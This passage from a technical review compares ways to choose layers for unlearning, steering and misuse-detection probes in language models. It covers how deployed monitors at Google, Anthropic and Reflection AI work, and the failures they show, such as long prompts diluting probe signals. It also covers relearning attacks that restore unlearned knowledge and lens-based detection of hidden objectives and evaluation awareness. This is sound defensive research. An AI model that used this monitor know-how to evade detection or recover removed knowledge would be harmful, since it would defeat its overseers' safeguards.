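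None of these studies combines planted knowledge, an equal-sized random control and a recovery test, but the released LACUNA models would make this possible. Researchers could apply the oracle's objective to the true weights in one copy of a model and to an equal number of other weights in a second copy, then train both further. If the knowledge came back equally in both, the oracle's resistance to recovery would come from its objective or from changing fewer weights. If less came back in the copy changed at the true weights, Lee and colleagues' result would hold for suppression but not for removal.

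### Layer choice in unlearning

The planted-knowledge experiments do not show whether early layers are better than late ones. Lee and colleagues spread both sets of vectors over all the layers, and Boglioni and colleagues scattered the data across nearly all of them. Neither study compares attention with MLPs as places to intervene.

Guo and colleagues' fact-lookup weights for the sports data are just the MLPs in a band of early layers, so a developer who followed the early-MLP rule of thumb might have chosen nearly the same weights without training any probes. The results don't show whether the analysis improves on a fixed early band, because the random MLPs used for comparison came from the whole model. Restricting the update to MLPs didn't help by itself in the basketball test. Updating all MLPs left multiple-choice accuracy at 27.9%, compared with 19.6% after updating the whole model.

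Most direct comparisons of layers use RMU, which Nathaniel Li and colleagues introduced in 2024. RMU needs a layer $\ell$, and minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{forget}\left\|h^{(\ell)} - c\,u\right\|^2 + \alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{retain}\left\|h^{(\ell)} - h_0^{(\ell)}\right\|^2$$

where $h^{(\ell)}$ is the activation at that layer, $h_0^{(\ell)}$ is its value in the original model, $u$ is a random direction and $c$ sets how far to push. The first term turns activations on unwanted text into something close to noise, and the second keeps activations on other text where they were. RMU usually updates weights in layer $\ell$ and the two layers before it.

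Papers apply RMU at different layers, even in nearly identical models. *Composable Interventions for Language Models* (2024) used layer 3 of Llama 3 8B after a search in which most settings either had no effect or badly damaged the model. *REVS* (2024) used layer 7 of the same model to remove email addresses and social security numbers. Lee and colleagues used layer 21 of Llama 3.1 8B. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025) compared layers 11, 22 and 33 and recommended layer 22 as the default because unlearning was unstable at layer 33.

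Dosajh and Sanghi (2025), in *Mr. Snuffleupagus at SemEval-2025 Task 4*, made the most complete comparison. They applied unlearning to each group of three neighbouring layers in a 16-layer OLMo model, using a version of RMU that adjusts $c$ automatically. The task was to remove creative texts, invented personal details and real documents. The table shows some of the results. The privacy score is 1 when an attacker can't tell whether a text was in the training data, and the overall score averages the other three columns.

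| Layers updated | Forgetting and retention | Privacy | MMLU | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 0.547 | 0.062 | 0.244 | 0.284 |
| 5–7 | 0.637 | 0.357 | 0.262 | 0.419 |
| 9–11 | 0.574 | 0.471 | 0.264 | 0.437 |
| 10–12 | 0.282 | 0.279 | 0.243 | 0.268 |
| 11–13 | 0.582 | 0.489 | 0.254 | 0.442 |
| 12–14 | 0.565 | 0.835 | 0.261 | 0.554 |
| 13–15 | 0.538 | 0.747 | 0.258 | 0.515 |

Layers 12 to 14 had the best overall score, but only because of their privacy score. Layers 5 to 7 were best for forgetting and retention. The MMLU scores don't help in choosing between layers, because they are all close to the 25% expected from guessing. The results also look noisy, because layers 10 to 12 scored far worse than the groups on either side, even though each of those groups has two of the same three layers.

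Dosajh and Sanghi conclude that later layers are better for removing details such as phone numbers, whereas the original RMU work used earlier layers for hazardous knowledge. The difference could come from the kind of knowledge or from the privacy score, but they didn't test both kinds of knowledge in the same model with the same measures.

Other recent work mostly favours later layers:

- *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) varied which layers to update in Llama 3.2 1B. On its main forgetting measure, where lower is better, the original model scored 5.80. Updating one late layer reduced this to 2.35, and updating eight mostly middle-to-late layers reduced it to 1.30 without lowering the utility score. Early layers forgot less and could do more damage.
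- *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) added a term to the training objective that acts on the activations at one layer. Results on TOFU were worse when that layer was early.
- *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning* (2025) included further training in its layer comparison. Applying its method at layer 23 or 32 limited the recovery of forgotten book text better than applying it earlier.

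These findings seem to conflict with Guo and colleagues' success in early MLPs, but some of the studies varied the layer where the objective measures activations, not the layers whose weights were updated. An objective at layer 32 can change weights in every layer before it, unless the developer freezes them. Those studies may therefore still have changed early MLPs, and they can't establish where the knowledge should be removed. *Forgetting Only What Matters* did vary which layers were updated, so its disagreement with Guo and colleagues is harder to explain, though the two studies used different facts, models and tests.

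Researchers can also use analysis to choose which layers to change for unlearning. In *KUDA*, Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use causal tracing to find layers whose MLPs contribute strongly to the target knowledge, then search for the best group of neighbouring layers. They update only MLPs because they found that changing attention tends to harm general ability. They report near-complete removal, with general ability falling by 3.1% on one benchmark and 1.7% on another. These headline results are for the whole method, which also includes a new training objective and a way of protecting retained knowledge, so they don't isolate the contribution of tracing.

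### Entangled knowledge

Where an unlearning method intervenes may matter less than how much structure the unwanted knowledge shares with the model's other knowledge. Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, tested this by varying the model instead of the unlearning method. They trained six language models, each with 254 million parameters, on English Wikipedia. The knowledge to forget was biology, about 3.7% of the text.

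Six models were trained with one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP units in each layer set aside for biology. During part of the training, biology articles could update only these weights, and the model sometimes processed other articles without them. The share of training steps that used this procedure was 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100%, depending on the model. As the share rose, the activations for biology and other articles grew further apart, with most of the change between 40% and 60%.

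Wybitul and colleagues then applied three unlearning methods to every model, without specifying which weights were reserved. At the same level of forgetting, WGA and RMU caused about four times less damage to other knowledge in the most separated models than in the ordinary one. With the third method, which moves all the weights away from their original values while training on retained text, the damage was only about 1.3 times lower, and the margins of error overlapped. More separation didn't always mean less damage, since the 20% model did about as well as the most separated models under RMU.

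This is good evidence that the way a model stores knowledge affects how cleanly unlearning can remove it. It doesn't fully distinguish the effect of entanglement from that of location, because the training that separated biology from other topics also concentrated it in a few weights. Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure may also have changed other properties of the models. Still, the unlearning methods achieved the benefit without using information about where biology was stored.

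Entanglement could help explain why finding the right weights in an ordinary model is not enough. If those weights also hold knowledge the developer wants to keep, even a perfectly targeted update will damage that knowledge. Boglioni and colleagues suggest confining sensitive data to particular weights during training, where possible, so that a later update can target them separately.

How easily a model recovers unlearned knowledge may also depend on which directions in its activations the unlearning changes. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) found that existing methods mainly change the dominant directions, those along which the activations vary most, and that further training easily reverses these changes. Changes along minor directions were harder to reverse. Two updates to the same weights could therefore differ in how long they last, which is another reason to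 compare locations with the same training objective.

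## When analysis is worth its cost in safety tools

In many experiments so far, analysing the model first gave little or no improvement over a good fixed location. A small improvement can still be worth a lot in a safeguard that handles millions of prompts. Its value also depends on how much harm failures do, so even a large improvement can be worth little. The standard approach in decision theory is to compare the value of the information with the resources needed to get it.

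### The value of information

Let $U(\ell)$ be the benefit of intervening at location $\ell$. A developer who does no analysis should pick the location with the highest expected benefit. Analysis produces a result $s$, such as a causal trace or a probe's accuracy, and the developer can then pick the location with the highest expected benefit given that result. The expected gain is

$$V = \mathbb{E}_s\left[\max_\ell \mathbb{E}[U(\ell) \mid s]\right] - \max_\ell \mathbb{E}[U(\ell)]$$

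and the analysis is worth doing when $V$ exceeds its cost.

$V$ is zero if no result would change the choice of location, however accurate the analysis is. $V$ also can't exceed the gain from an oracle choice. When Datta and colleagues edited zsRE facts in Llama 2, each fact's own best layer beat the best single layer by 0.2 percentage points, so no analysis of individual facts could have gained more than that in rewrite accuracy. On WikiBio in Gemma 3, the limit was 7.6 points, so a good analysis could have been worth some effort.

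In theory, $V$ is never negative because the developer can ignore the result, but in practice people follow results that mislead them. In Aya, Nelwan and Wicaksono's method of ranking layers for each prompt did slightly worse than using one fixed set of layers.

Some costs arise once and others arise with every input. If an analysis costs $C_0$ up front and $c$ per input, and gains $g$ per input, it pays over $N$ inputs when

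$$N(g - c) > C_0$$

A one-off sweep uses no additional resources per input, so if it helps at all, its total benefit eventually outweighs the resources spent on it. Input-specific analysis is never worthwhile if the resources it uses on each input outweigh the benefit, and a larger deployment increases the loss.

### Counting model runs

The table gives rough compute estimates for a model with 32 layers and 1,024 attention heads, measured in runs of the model on a short text. A backward pass counts as two runs. The estimates assume 50 prompts or pairs of prompts, six steering strengths and, for the learned selector, the 400 training prompts per behaviour used in *Where to Steer*.

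| Method | Runs before use | Extra cost for each new input |
|---|---|---|
| Rule of thumb | 0 | None |
| Concept-level score such as $d'$ | None beyond those that made the steering vector | None |
| Layer sweep | 9,600 | None |
| Attribution patching, all heads | 200 | None |
| Full patching, all heads | 51,200 | None |
| Learned selector for each input | 76,800 | One text embedding and a small network |
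| Full patching of heads on each input | 0 | 1,024 runs |

The selector needs eight times as many runs as the sweep only because it uses 400 prompts instead of 50. Training the selector takes little time by comparison, and took under a minute in *Where to Steer*.

For the methods that rank heads, the table leaves out the tuning that follows, which can take far more computation than the ranking. Sankaranarayanan and colleagues needed only 150 passes through the model for attribution patching, three for each pair of prompts, but they then tested each ranking at 120 settings on 50 prompts. This required 6,000 written responses for each ranking and steering method, so skipping the analysis would have saved almost no computation. A fixed rule saves much computation only if it also shortens the tuning. An analysis can also save more computation than it uses by shortening this work, as $d'$ does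 by cutting the number of layers to try and Layer Gradient Analysis does by avoiding trial edits.

Besides the extra runs, patching needs a contrasting prompt and the response that prompt should produce. Researchers can write 50 such pairs for one behaviour, but a deployed tool would have to generate one for every new user prompt before it could start patching. That is a good reason to do this kind of analysis once per concept.

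### Cheap failures and expensive ones

Suppose a company steers a chatbot to flatter its users less. Steering works on 84% of prompts with a layer chosen by rule of thumb, 90% with the best layer from a sweep, and 91% with a layer chosen for each prompt. Each failure makes an answer slightly worse, which the company counts as a one-cent loss.

The sweep costs 20 dollars and gains $0.06 \times 1 = 0.06$ cents per prompt, so it pays for itself after about 33,000 prompts. Choosing a layer for each prompt is more accurate than using the fixed layer, but it costs 0.1 cents per prompt and gains only a further $0.01 \times 1 = 0.01$ cents. That is a net loss of 0.09 cents per prompt, or 900 dollars per million prompts, compared with the fixed layer.

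Now suppose the company uses the same kind of intervention to stop the model from helping with cyberattacks. One prompt in 10,000 is a serious attempt. The fixed layer fails on 10% of these attempts and the analysis lowers that to 4%. Each failure costs 5,000 dollars. The gain per prompt, in dollars, is

$$0.0001 \times (0.10 - 0.04) \times 5{,}000 = 0.03$$

The benefit is 3 cents, thirty times the cost of the analysis. But the success rate over all prompts rises by only 0.0006 percentage points, so comparing averages would never reveal it. False alarms could still reverse the result. If each wrongly refused request costs one dollar, wrongly refusing an extra 2.9% of requests would cancel the gain.

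The second example depends on the analysis helping with the rare prompts, and an average gain on ordinary prompts is poor evidence that it does. Small test sets are also too noisy to establish this. With 50 harmful prompts per method, the standard error of the difference between a 10% and a 4% failure rate is about 5 points, nearly as large as the difference itself. With about 140 prompts per method, the difference would be two standard errors.

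The company could also analyze only suspicious prompts. Suppose a cheap monitor flags 5% of prompts, including 90% of the serious attempts. The average cost of the analysis falls by 95%, and the gain falls from 3 cents to 2.7 cents per prompt. If the analysis costs 0.1 cents, screening saves 0.095 cents and loses 0.3, so it isn't worthwhile. It is worthwhile only if the analysis costs more than about 0.32 cents per prompt.

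### How laboratories choose layers for monitors

Large developers now use probes to detect misuse. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) used a fixed layer for the probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks in Google's Gemini. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* describes this layer only as "from the middle of the model".

A linear probe that averaged over the whole prompt missed 99.1% of attacks placed in very long prompts, because the ordinary text diluted the signal. The selected probe, which looks for the highest-scoring short stretch of text, missed 3.0%. Both probes read the same kind of activations from one layer, so changing how the probe combines information across tokens largely fixed the failure without deeper analysis of the model. This change was also cheaper than training on long prompts, which raised the training cost 22-fold.

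Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) avoids choosing a layer by training a linear probe on the activations of every layer at once to detect help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In tests on Claude Sonnet 4, about 1.4% of attacks succeeded when the probe read all layers, and more succeeded whenever it read fewer. The extra layers add very little computation. The researchers estimate that an all-layer probe on Google's Gemma 3 27B takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate classifier model with 4 billion weights.

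Using more layers works for probes because reading a layer doesn't change the model, but steering at more layers can backfire. *Where to Steer* uses a selector to rank layers. In Llama, steering at the top two layers instead of one raised mean steerability from 1.50 to 1.75 with a fixed vector, but cut it from 2.36 to 1.19 with a vector predicted for each prompt.

Reflection AI searched only three layers when it built a probe for its Beam model (Alfano, Stein and colleagues, 2026, *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*). It compared six types of probe at layers 23, 26 and 30 under various training settings, for a total of 648 configurations. Three types worked best at layer 26 and three at layer 30. The best layer therefore seems to depend on the probe as well as on the model and the task, though the differences between layers may have been small. When Alfano and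 colleagues compare their probe with those from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, they list how each one transforms activations, combines tokens and learns from labels, but not which layer it uses.

In *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders for activation monitoring*, Tillman and Mossing (2025) at OpenAI describe a linear probe on a particular layer as the baseline approach. They did better by first asking the model a question about the property of interest and then probing its activations. In their summary of the work, *Investigating task-specific prompts and sparse autoencoders*, they note that the question requires extra computation every time the monitor runs.

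None of these monitors chooses a layer for each input. Two of the laboratories do spend more on some inputs, but they do so by having another model read the text. In the Gemini study, a language model checked only the prompts on which the probe was unsure. The combination had a lower error than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone at about one-fiftieth of the cost, although the error bars overlap. In Anthropic's system for Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to a second classifier. The final score gave the probe a weight of 0.55 and the classifier 0.45. In a month-long trial on real traffic, the system flagged 0.05% of queries.

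These systems follow the value-of-information rule fairly closely. If the probe is already confident, a second check has little value because it is unlikely to change the decision. A steering tool could apply the same reasoning by using a fixed layer by default and choosing another only when a measurement that takes little compute suggests that the default will fail. Such a measurement is hard to find. Hundia and colleagues tried to predict steering success on individual prompts, but their method was unreliable for written answers.

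Unlearning researchers also mostly use a fixed layer, taken from earlier work or from a search on the model.

### The argument over pragmatic interpretability

Interpretability researchers disagree more broadly about how much detailed analysis is worth doing at all. In late 2025, Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering of networks. It would instead work directly on safety problems and measure progress on proxy tasks, which are tests that stand in for the real goal. The team recommends "method minimalism", which means starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting, steering and probing, and turning to complex ones only after those have failed.

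In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda (2025) describes Anthropic's attempt to study evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it, in a Claude Sonnet model. He reports that simple steering worked better than more complex methods. For choosing where to intervene, starting with simple methods would suggest sweeping the layers before tracing anything.

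Critics object to judging research by results specified in advance. An Alignment Forum reply to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* argues that it is nearly impossible to predict how the most important breakthroughs will be useful, citing Newton and Darwin. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a blog post, describes detailed mechanistic work as a slow bet that understanding networks will prove useful in ways nobody can specify yet. It concedes that this bet is hard to defend when people expect powerful AI soon. It objects that pragmatic researchers keep the tools of interpretability but judge them by whether a chosen downstream metric improves.

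The argument about breakthroughs is weak when a developer is choosing a layer for a particular tool. The developer knows what the tool is for and can measure whether it works, so an analysis that doesn't improve the tool has failed. The argument is stronger for basic research, where nobody can estimate the probability and payoff that the value-of-information rule requires.

The complaint about metrics does apply to tools. Many researchers had treated a successful fact edit as evidence of where the fact was stored, until Hase and colleagues found that edits also succeed in other layers. Lee and colleagues' unlearning measures couldn't distinguish knowledge the model had lost from knowledge it had stopped showing. In both cases the metric improved for a reason that had little to do with the original question. A pragmatist can answer that the remedy is a better metric, such as a recovery test.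 This seems right, but realising which test is missing often takes some mechanistic understanding.

Detailed analysis may also be most useful for auditing, where the aim is to discover what a model is doing before deciding what to change. The research digest *AI Safety at the Frontier* highlighted a 2026 paper on the Jacobian lens, which describes an activation by its average causal effect on the model's outputs. According to the digest, the lens reveals evaluation awareness, strategic deliberation and hidden objectives in the model's representations before they reach any output. An auditor can't train an ordinary probe for an objective that nobody suspects, because there are no labelled examples. Because the lens relies on an average, a researcher can compute it once and apply it to any number of inputs, avoiding the heavy computation that tracing requires for each input.

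### Reasons to keep the location fixed

Using a fixed location takes less computation than analyzing each input, but for safety tools it may matter more that other people can check the location. *Undercurrent* (2026), a system for running probes on live traffic, keeps the choice of what to capture in a configuration that people can review separately from the probe's code. A fixed layer is a single number in that configuration, but to check a learned selector, a reviewer also has to examine a trained network, its training data and the model that produces the text embeddings. The best version in *Where to Steer* relied on a commercial embedding model, which raises problems of privacy and reproducibility. An attacker who controls the wording of a prompt may also be able to influence which layer the selector picks.

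A fixed rule also leaves fewer choices that could overfit the validation prompts. Suppose steering works on 80% of new prompts at every one of 32 layers. On 50 validation prompts, each layer's score has a standard error of 5.7 points. If the errors were independent, the best of the 32 layers would score about 92% by luck, and the best of three would score about 85%. Testing every layer on the same prompts makes the errors more alike, which reduces this overestimate but doesn't remove it.

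More data reduces the bias too. Alfano and colleagues tried three layers instead of one, which tripled the number of configurations, but their validation set contained 2,544 conversations with harmful content, so the standard error at a detection rate of 94% is only about half a percentage point. A developer with that much data can search more widely, while one with 50 prompts should consider only a few layers.

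### Reasons to analyse

Analysis helps developers most when they move to a new kind of model. Choe and colleagues found that early attention modules mattered more than MLPs for recall in Qwen models, and Raj's best steering layers were clearly later in Qwen than in the other models. A default copied from Llama could therefore select the wrong modules or layers in Qwen. A single sweep or averaged measurement on the new model should be enough to correct the default, so a change of model isn't a reason to analyse every input.

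Inputs that differ from the tuning data are a better argument for analyzing each input, but the evidence from deployed monitors is mixed. At the same threshold, Alfano and colleagues' probe flagged 2.5% of harmless conversations from their synthetic data, 6.9% from deployment data and about 19% from an outside testing company, though the last figure is very uncertain. A monitor tuned on one source can therefore make more errors on another. It is unknown whether a different layer would have helped, and in the Gemini study a different type of probe was enough for long prompts. *Where to Steer* provides more direct evidence. On reworded prompts, steering at the fixed layer sometimes pushed Qwen in the wrong direction on average, and the selector corrected this. In a safety tool, a few such reversals could outweigh good average performance.

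Careful analysis can make a large difference when choosing small units such as heads, but a faster approximation may not be enough. When Sankaranarayanan and colleagues steered 3% of the heads in Qwen towards refusal, full patching easily beat random choice, but attribution patching, the faster approximation, did not. At 10% of the heads, neither method had an advantage. Full patching is therefore worth the extra compute only if the developer has a reason to steer very few heads. Avoiding damage to general ability isn't a convincing reason, because the smallest effective sets of heads tended to cause the most damage.

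Side effects are a reason to measure more outcomes at each candidate layer. For example, adding a mathematics test to Raj's sweep would have multiplied the computation by a small factor and might have led to a layer where intervening did less damage to mathematical ability. This simple kind of analysis requires no theory of where the model stores anything.

After unlearning, analysis is useful as a check even if it didn't improve the choice of which weights to change. A developer who has tried to remove instructions for making a weapon needs to know whether the model still contains them. Further training on related text and probes at several layers can both reveal knowledge that doesn't show up in answers to ordinary questions. The check happens once per model release, and a missed failure could be extremely harmful, so this case is much more like the cyberattack example than the chatbot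 one.

### A reporting standard

Many of the disagreements in this field come from weak baselines. A study that proposes a way of choosing locations should report five things:

1. **The best fixed layer.** The researchers should find it by a sweep on the same model and behaviour, with the strength tuned as carefully as for the new method. If the task has two possible answers, they should also try one fixed layer for each answer, since this nearly matched or beat the choice for each prompt in Nelwan and Wicaksono's tests.
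2. **Random locations.** One random set is not enough, because sets of the same size can differ greatly. Kadir and Sonntag used at least 20 and reported the range. The random locations should get the same steering strengths and the same training as the selected ones.
3. **A depth-only baseline.** For heads or individual weights, this means random choices with the same number in every layer as the selected set. For whole layers, it means a fixed relative depth that someone chose before seeing the results. Without it, a method may get credit for avoiding the last few layers, which a rule of thumb could do for nothing.
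4. **Held-out selection.** The researchers should choose the location on one set of prompts and report results on another, preferably from a different source. *Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (2026) did this for its monitors. For each concept, it trained probes at six depths on one dataset and kept the probe that did best on a second dataset from another source. Kramár and colleagues likewise used different kinds of prompts for validation and testing, so that they wouldn't tune a threshold to the test data.
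5. **Total compute.** The total should include data collection, discarded settings, training and the cost per input multiplied by a realistic number of inputs. It should also include the baseline's search, and the study should compare the methods at equal budgets. This can change the result, as it did in Llama for Nelwan and Wicaksono's two fixed sets of layers.
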